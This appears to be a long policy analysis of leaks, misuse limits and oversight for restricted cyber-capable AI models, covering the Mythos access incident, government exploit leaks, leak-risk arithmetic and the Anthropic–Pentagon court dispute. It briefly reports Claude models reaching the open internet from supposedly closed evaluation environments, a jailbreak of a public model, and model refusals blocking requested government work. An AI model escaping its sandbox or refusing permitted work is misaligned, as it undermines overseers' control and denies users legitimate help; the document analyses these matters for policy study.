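The leak involved two suppliers. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access through that job. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group also had information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Accounts differ on how much the worker did. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*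 says the worker broke into the protected environment and then let colleagues in, while The Next Web says only that the worker appears to have helped, at least in part.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. It did not dispute in these statements that outsiders had used the model. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access, so for two weeks either nobody had noticed the group or nobody had managed to remove it.

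Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, and several basic facts remain unknown:

- **The vendor.** Anthropic did not name it.
- **Who ran the environment.** An AFP report, Khaleej Times' *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*, refers to a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors. The Next Web blames a gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's. If Anthropic ran the system, it could have fixed the weakness itself.
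- **What the group did.** Its members said they were curious, and it reportedly launched no cyberattacks. Only the records of their requests could confirm this.
- **How far the access spread.** No one has shown whether a member passed it on, or whether anyone else found the same way in.
- **When it ended.** It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg got in touch.

The contractor worked for Anthropic, not for one of the organisations in Project Glasswing, so better checks on customers would not have prevented this case. A developer that spends weeks examining a defence agency's application should examine its own suppliers at least as closely, because some suppliers' staff may be able to access the same model without applying.

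David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because 40 companies, and so probably thousands of people, had the model. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in if a random Discord group could, but that is a guess. A state has more skill and patience than a group of hobbyists, but these hobbyists had a colleague on the inside, and their success does not show that anyone else had one.

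The House members pointed out that the incident was not a theft of model weights. Once Anthropic closed the route, the group would have lost access to the model but kept any answers it had saved.

### The reported access by a China-linked group

A more serious allegation followed in June. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had restricted Anthropic's newest models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim comes from one anonymous person. Albergotti could not establish how the White House had learned of the suspected access, which organisation had used the model, or how it had gained access.

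It is unclear which model the person meant. Albergotti describes Mythos as a model launched in April, which fits Mythos Preview. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) takes the same report to be about Mythos 5, and adds "if confirmed". Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in the same week as the government's order, so a group would have had to reach it within days of the launch or during earlier testing. By then, customers had had Mythos Preview for two months.

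Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the export controls. The company prohibits using its products from within China, but the ban does not stop people who hide their location.

The public explanations for the order concern the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix it. According to an account on Rep. Liccardo's office website, Anthropic said Amazon's warning appeared to have triggered the ban. The government could have been worried about both the jailbreak of the public model and a foreign group's access to the restricted model, which are separate failures.

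No evidence of the Chinese access has become public, but that is weak evidence either way, since a government that learned of it through intelligence would want to protect its source. The report gives anyone running an access programme a reason to check whether their own records could settle such a question. If a government asked whether a foreign group had used the model in May, the developer would need to know who used each account and from where. If it stored prompts for only 30 days, it would have few prompts from May left to examine by the end of June.

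### How well governments have kept their exploits

An intelligence agency can argue that it deserves more trust than a bank because protecting secrets is central to its work. Agencies and their contractors have held powerful exploits for years, so their record is a reasonable test of that argument. However, the public hears only about the exploits that leaked, so the record can show that leaks happen and how they happen, but not what share of exploits leak.

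**EternalBlue** exploited a flaw in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other tools in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue among other methods. It started in Ukraine and did around $10 billion of damage worldwide.

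Researchers could confirm from the code that WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in May 2017 that the exploits came from the NSA, and former officials told reporters the same, but the agency has not publicly confirmed it. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya. None has stood trial. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they obtained the tools.

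**The Trenchant case** is better documented because the thief confessed in court. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of a US defence contractor that develops exploits. In his October 2025 guilty plea, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The contractor was supposed to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies. A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026.

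The department's announcement does not name the employer, but CyberScoop identifies it as Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris. Williams had the kind of background that reassures vetting officers, having earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, as Lawfare reports.

Williams sold the components under several written contracts with the broker, which paid him for each one and then for support. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, and he admitted that his employer lost $35 million. The broker advertises that it sells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

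It is less certain where the tools went next. The US Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, on the day of the sentence. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the Treasury's finding that the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, rightly calls this an allegation, because the Treasury does not have to prove such a finding in court before it imposes sanctions. A prosecutor said that the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices, but this does not show that anyone used them that way.

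Coruna is a set of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users in 2025. In February, Google captured parts of it while a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put it on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

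Google collected the whole kit from these scam sites. In one case, the criminals had deployed a version meant for testing, which left the exploits readable and revealed the names the developers used internally, apparently including "Coruna". It is unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next, but Google thinks the pattern suggests an active second-hand market in exploits. Google does not name the kit's maker in its report.

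iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further. The mobile security company believes that a state almost certainly built Coruna, "very likely the United States", and that someone then leaked or stole it. The summary's own fact box drops the caution and simply lists the kit as American. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) keeps to the weaker claim that it may have started as a US capability.

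The evidence of a link to an earlier campaign is firmer. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) ties the kit to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that the company uncovered in 2023. After examining the program files, Kaspersky concluded that the original developers had kept updating the same framework. Shared code is good evidence of shared authors, but not of who employed them. Google also found long explanatory comments in fluent English, which are consistent with an American origin but also with many others.

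Williams was selling exploits during the same years as Coruna, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected. According to Lawfare, prosecutors have not said which exploits he sold.

In the Trenchant case, a court established that a cleared contractor lost exploits meant only for governments. The accounts of where EternalBlue and Coruna came from are attributions, though the evidence for EternalBlue's origin is strong and widely accepted. These cases are enough to reject the claim that security clearances and guarded buildings keep such tools safe. They do not show that agencies are worse than companies at protecting them, since a software firm with a stockpile of exploits might have done no better.

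These cases concern exploits, so they apply most directly to the exploits that an agency's analysts would produce with a model. Williams stole eight components over three years from a company whose specialists had built them by hand. A model that writes 181 working exploits in one experiment would give an insider in the same position far more to steal. Williams was also the most senior manager in the business, and an alarm that goes only to the head of a unit is useless if that person is the thief. Records of who copied what should therefore also go to someone outside the unit, and no one should be able to take an exploit out alone.

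A model's weights are harder to steal than an exploit kit like Coruna, but their theft would do more lasting damage. Every flaw that Coruna exploits now has a fix, and the kit does not work on current iPhones. It was still worth using at the end of 2025 because many people had not updated their phones past the last version it could attack, released in December 2023. A stolen model would remain useful after an update because it could look for new flaws in each new version of the software.

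Using an exploit also exposes it. Google found Coruna because someone was attacking phones with it, and the people under attack can capture an exploit in the same way. An agency avoids this risk if it uses the model only to repair its own systems. If it uses the model's findings against others, some will eventually reach the other side, and whether the agency should keep or disclose a flaw depends partly on how soon that is likely to happen.

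### How the risk grows with the number of customers

Even a careful programme will probably have a leak if it admits enough customers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each customer has a 1% chance of a serious leak in any year, and that a leak at one has no effect on the others. The chance that a given customer has no leak is 0.99, so the chance that none of *n* customers has one is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one leak:

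chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Customers | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of customers that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |

These customer numbers are close to real ones. Early reports put Project Glasswing at about 40 organisations. Roughly 200 firms had access by the June shutdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 companies and institutions regain access, an unnamed source said in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

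The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has published data that would allow a good estimate. The formula is more useful for calculating how safe each customer would have to be. To keep the yearly chance of any leak at 10%, each of 40 customers could have at most about a 0.26% chance of leaking in a year. With 200 customers, the limit for each falls to about 0.05%, or one leak in roughly 1,900 years. No security team could show that it meets this standard. A developer that wants 200 customers should plan for a leak and decide beforehand how it will detect one, whom it will warn, and which accounts it will close.

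The risk of a leak also depends on how many people at each customer use the model. A bank with 2,000 users gives attackers more people to deceive, bribe or rob than an agency with five, so counting organisations understates the risk from large ones. Capping the number of users, as Anthropic does at 75 for Red Team Access, reduces the risk without cutting off any customer.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that leaks are independent. Many customers buy their login systems, cloud storage and contract staff from the same few suppliers. Suppose that half of each customer's 1% risk comes from one supplier that all 200 share, and the other half from the customer's own mistakes. An average of two customers a year still leak. The chance of at least one leak falls from 87% to about 63%, because some of the leaks now happen together. But there is a 0.5% chance each year that all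 200 customers leak at once, which is practically impossible if the risks are independent.

A shared supplier can make the yearly figure look better while making the worst case much worse. In practice, customers often keep their own weaknesses and the supplier gives attackers another way in, which worsens both the yearly figure and the worst case.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a shared failure involving tests rather than customers. During several cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models that were supposed to stay in a closed environment reached the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside company. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and counted four such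 evaluations, all built by the same partner. Anyone who had treated the four evaluations as separate risks would have badly misjudged the chance of all four failing.

The April case involved a different kind of dependence, because information that hackers took from Mercor later helped another group get in through a different supplier. A leak can raise the risk at another company months later, even if the two have never dealt with each other. It can also lower that risk if the first victim discloses the leak quickly enough for others to close the same gap.

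All customers of a hosted model share one supplier, the developer. According to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary on the news site AiSeek, researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent in October 2026 to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They saw some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said it had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access that day. It also said that customers' conversations and the model weights were untouched. A criminal with the same access might have learned from sales records which organisations use the model and whom to impersonate.

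For national security customers, the shared supplier may be a cloud contractor that runs a classified network for several agencies. If those agencies use a single copy of the model, thieves have fewer copies of the weights to steal, but the agencies' findings are also gathered in one place. The agencies can limit the damage from a breach by storing their findings separately, each with its own encryption keys, so that an intruder in one agency's files can't read the others'.

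A developer can ask each applicant which suppliers will be able to reach the model or its results, and keep the answers in one list. The list might show that 60 customers rely on the same small contractor, which no one would notice by reading each application separately. The developer could then require that contractor to meet a higher standard or use a separate login for each client. If the contractor later reported a break-in, the developer would know the same day which accounts to suspend.

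## Holding government users to limits by contract and by training

A supplier can limit how a government agency uses a model by writing the limit into the contract or by training the model to refuse. Suspending an account stops an outsider who has stolen a login, but it does much less to stop an approved agency from using the model for something the supplier never agreed to. On a classified network, the supplier may have no account to suspend. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested both methods in 2026, and two federal courts reached different conclusions about the dispute.

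### What the contracts permit

OpenAI's terms for government users of Trusted Access for Cyber allow only lawful, authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, a government network or protected infrastructure. They bar offensive operations, gaining unauthorised access, deploying or improving malware, phishing, stealing data, and sabotage.

The outright bar closes a gap in the terms that apply to every customer, which forbid targeting live systems "without authorization". An intelligence team with a lawful order to enter a foreign network could argue that its own government had authorised it, even though the network's owner had not. The bar still leaves some cases unclear. If someone attacks a team through a third party's server, the team might call disabling that server defence. An exploit that an agency writes to test its own routers will also work on a foreign ministry's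 routers of the same kind.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for defence work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks a target without a human decision. A military unit planning to break into a foreign network would therefore have breached OpenAI's cyber terms but not Anthropic's policy.

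On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Such a clause leaves the law as the only limit, with none set by the supplier. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, and in secret work they may be the only ones who do. Hacking a foreign government usually breaks that country's law but can be legal for a US agency under US law.

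| Terms | Offensive cyber operations | Other limits on use | What the supplier can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's government cyber terms | Barred | Defensive work within the approved scope only | Suspend or end access |
| Anthropic's defence usage policy, January 2026 | Allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Nothing technical once the department has deployed the model |
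| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule | Allowed if lawful | Only those in the law | Nothing, unless the use is unlawful |

As written, the Pentagon's rule conflicts with OpenAI's ban on offensive operations whenever a military unit uses the cyber programme. It is unclear how the two apply together.

OpenAI's separate agreement with the Pentagon provides for cloud filters and cleared staff, which give the company some chance of noticing a forbidden use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was criticising a rival hours after the Pentagon had dropped his company, so his opinion is weak evidence. The technical conditions will matter most if OpenAI's filters block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI would then need a contractual right to leave the filters on.

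News reports in May 2026 described a contract for the NSA that would bar the agency from processing Americans' data. It is unclear whether the parties signed it. A limit on a type of data is easier to check than a ban on "mass surveillance", because an auditor can look for American names and numbers without deciding how much surveillance counts as "mass". The limit would still be hard to apply at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, because some of those communications are with Americans.

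All these terms limit a customer only if the supplier finds out about a breach, can prove it, and has a remedy that the customer would want to avoid. Government customers can escape some of the usual remedies. For example, OpenAI's cyber terms require customers who misuse their access to cover OpenAI's losses to third parties, without a cap, but exempt government bodies that cannot legally make that promise. US federal agencies generally cannot promise to pay unlimited future costs.

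### Limits trained into the model

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so it works on an isolated network where the supplier cannot see how the model is used. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court notes, for example, that Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

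Training is a good way to enforce a ban on nerve agents because a request for one is usually easy to recognise. Mass surveillance is harder to recognise from a single request. A program that matches phone numbers with locations could help to find a kidnapped child or to track everyone who attended a protest, and the model writing it may not have access to the list of numbers or the nationalities of the people on it. An agency could also divide the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks, as the Chinese group did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

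Models trained to refuse certain requests also refuse some legitimate ones by mistake. If a model wrongly refused one legitimate request in 1,000, a unit sending 10,000 legitimate requests a day would get about ten wrong refusals. An analyst can rephrase a question, but a system helping to defend a ship may not have time to try again.

A government buyer can also test for these limits before it accepts the model. The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude would probably reveal an open refusal, and the department could then decline to install that version. Any limit that remained would be one the department had accepted or its tests had missed. If a supplier deliberately hid a limit, that would be close to sabotage, which Congress passed the supply-chain laws to prevent. Training can therefore help enforce a limit that a government has agreed to, but it is a poor way to impose one that the government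 has rejected.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

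Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. The California court described these private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if Anthropic did not suit its needs.

The public argument became sharper. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The department was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

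The break came within ten days:

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for accepting "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.
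- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
- **27 February.** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
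- **2–3 March.** Michael completed a four-page risk memo, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received the notices. On the same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law, Section 3252, covers the department's national security systems, and Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in an ordinary federal court. Anthropic sued in Northern California, where it also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), applies across the government, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

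The California court blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm but thought the balance favoured the government. It did not yet consider who was right. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation and that Anthropic had filed a second challenge.

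### The California ruling of August 2026

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech rests on the following steps:

1. Amodei was speaking about a matter of public concern, the limits on military and police use of AI. The First Amendment protects such speech even during contract negotiations.
2. The government's penalties would deter an ordinary company from speaking. The government did not dispute this.
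3. The speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" when he announced them, and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile "through the press".
4. The government therefore had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. It could not, because the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk.

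The government weakened its position on the fourth point by telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the danger, which makes it harder to believe that the government penalized Anthropic only for refusing the clause.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. She read the law as covering covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking difficult questions or insisting on its terms.

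The California court treated the usage policy as a purely contractual limit. After dropping its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, the government had little left except a general lack of trust.

The department had also skipped required steps. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond first, and its records contained no discussion of a less drastic measure. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

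Anthropic lost its broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude or accept Anthropic's two limits. The department can still change suppliers through normal purchasing rules.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 2026

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out much of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

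1. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Unlike Section 3252, it does not require an adversary.
2. "Manipulate" can simply mean to arrange, operate or control something. The supplier's motive is therefore irrelevant.
3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it manipulates how the product works.
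4. The department had reason to fear a failure. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing work that government users requested, and the question about the overseas operation left officials unsure what it would do next time.
5. Hegseth could reasonably choose a clean break over a slow and uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Katsas wrote that the case raised hard questions about a powerful technology, but that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks.

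Step four has the weakest factual support. The best-documented refusals came from the commercial model at the CDC, and Anthropic fixed that problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that once the claim about deployed models was gone, the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

The majority accepted that due process allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. It disagreed with the California court on free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy but found that it had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which depends on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department kept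 negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, acting only when Anthropic gave its final refusal.

The California court also relied on timing. Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years, and the trouble started only when the argument became public. But the timing cannot show whether the government was retaliating for the criticism or responding to the company's position on the contract, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both Anthropic's final answer on the contract and its sharpest public criticism. The other evidence is mixed. Hegseth's announcement combined insults about ideology with a plain demand for access. Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation, since it cites the press coverage as a reason the risk had increased.

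The majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover many ordinary business practices. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and that any developer who sends updates could "manipulate" a product. The government must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But courts usually defer to such findings, as the D.C. Circuit did here, so these conditions may protect suppliers less than they appear to.

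### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She relied on a common rule for reading laws, that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. A company that openly enforces limits its customer knows about is not being subversive or deceptive. Her reading also gives the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" a purpose. On the majority's reading they are nearly redundant, because the last phrase already covers almost everything they describe.

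Henderson also worried about the next contractor to disagree with the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her description of that contractor's choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk becoming an official security threat. She did not rule on the free speech claim, because she thought the law did not authorise the designation.

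Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic also objected that there was no hearing before the designation and repeated its retaliation claim.

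A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a brief supporting the request. They argued that Hegseth announced his conclusion before the department found reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when the record of what Congress said about the law pointed to different threats.

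The government filed its opposition on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split between the judges also makes a rehearing more likely. The petition was still pending in late November.

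The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. A court in California blocked the wider bans, which covered use by other agencies and contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The NSA has been an exception to the Pentagon's exclusion and has continued to use an Anthropic model.

### Why an enforceable limit is risky for the supplier

The two rulings leave suppliers with a dilemma. Anthropic did well in California partly because it had no technical way to enforce its limits on deployed models, so it could not interfere with a military operation. But this also meant that its limits depended on the department's honesty. Anthropic lost in Washington partly because it could enforce limits through training. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able" to do so, and that the department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system might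 "fail to engage".

A supplier cannot fully avoid this by putting its limits only in the contract. Every developer can train its models to refuse requests. If a supplier also insists on a contractual limit, the government can treat that as a sign that it is willing to train its model to refuse, and argue that the next version might enforce the limit.

OpenAI's filters raise the same problem. Under the majority's definition, a company that filters a military customer's requests controls how the product works at least as directly as one that trains a model. OpenAI is safer because the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, but the Pentagon had also worked with Anthropic's restrictions for two years before objecting to them. A supplier is protected only while officials accept its terms, and a new secretary may reject them.

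The Pentagon has serious reasons for refusing such limits. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but the public has no vote on who runs an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that accountable officials must decide how to fight a war. The institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm.

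Reliability is the more practical concern. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and a model that follows broad principles may interpret them in a way nobody predicted. Large military systems also combine products from many companies. If each company set its own limits, officers would have to remember which component might refuse which order. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If that account is right, a commander could have had to wait on a phone call during an attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

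Anthropic did not think Claude could yet select and attack targets reliably, and Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from studying the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer has good reason to forbid uses in which it knows its product may fail. Michael's own memo supports part of this argument. He described AI models as opaque and acutely vulnerable to manipulation, which is a reason for caution about any supplier's model that chooses targets by itself.

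The case against mass surveillance depends less on model failures. Anthropic's main argument was that Congress had not written existing law with AI in mind, though it also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, US agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read the records, staff time limited what an agency could learn. A model could combine millions of records into a profile of each person. Every step might be lawful, in which case an "any lawful use" clause would permit the result.

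Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Anthropic's warning about weapons will lose force as models improve, and the department can run its own tests. The company's view on surveillance is partly an opinion about what the law ought to be, on which a software company has no special authority. The government's argument about elected control is strongest when the military has no alternative. If the military can easily buy another model, it can weigh a supplier's limits like any other product feature. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, which weakens his claim that the company was seizing a veto over military operations.

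The government may have fewer alternatives for cyber-capable models, because only a few developers make the strongest ones. This gives a supplier more bargaining power and makes a refusal more dangerous to the agency. Anthropic's two limits had little to do with hacking, so the courts have not considered a bar like OpenAI's on offensive cyber operations. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a model trained to enforce such a bar would probably count as a supply-chain risk if the secretary decided it was one.

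### The remedies a supplier has left

Refusing to sell is the most reliable way for a company to keep its own model out of a use it opposes. The company has to refuse before delivery, and refusing does not stop the government from buying a similar model elsewhere. Refusal can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a supplier with an indispensable model might not be free to refuse. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act could force a company to supply a model without its restrictions.

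**Ending the contract** works best when the supplier hosts the model. OpenAI can suspend or terminate access to its cyber programme at its sole discretion. Anthropic could cancel an agreement, but the copy of Claude Gov on a classified network would keep working. Even with a hosted model, a supplier that cut off a military customer during an operation would cause the failure that the Pentagon fears and give it strong grounds for a designation. A notice period would reduce that danger, but it would also give an agency time to finish the forbidden work. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out, so a company that left abruptly might face legal consequences as well as lost business.

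Suing over a breach would be difficult. The evidence would mostly be prompts and answers that the supplier has never seen, and the government can ask a court to exclude state secrets. Anthropic also supplied the department through other companies, and it was those companies that agreed to its usage policy. A subcontractor usually has no contract with the government to sue over, so Anthropic might have to sue its own business partner.

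Suing over a penalty is more realistic. Anthropic got its first court order in California in less than three weeks, but the designation under the other law stayed in force. The government could lose one case and still exclude the company by winning the other. Neither court could make the Pentagon respect the two limits, because Anthropic had asked only that the government stop punishing it for insisting on them.

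Publicity won Anthropic the support of former judges, retired officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who all filed briefs on its side in the D.C. Circuit. The publicity did not persuade the Pentagon to change its terms, and Michael's memo shows that officials held the company's public statements against it. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects a supplier's advocacy, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic had suffered for speaking out.

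A company can publicly dispute the terms of a contract because it knows them, but it can't expose a breach it doesn't know about. The Anthropic engineers who reportedly work inside the NSA might see a forbidden use, but they could face prosecution if they described classified work to a journalist.

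## Overseeing use inside the government

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. A supplier sees little of such work and has few remedies, so the government's own overseers have to provide most of the restraint.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and much of their account is unconfirmed. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two of them said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. No one has confirmed that Mythos was used in an attack or that the engineers helped with one. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and only later began to explore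 offensive work. Offensive use would not in itself have broken Anthropic's rules, because its January 2026 policy for defence customers allowed it.

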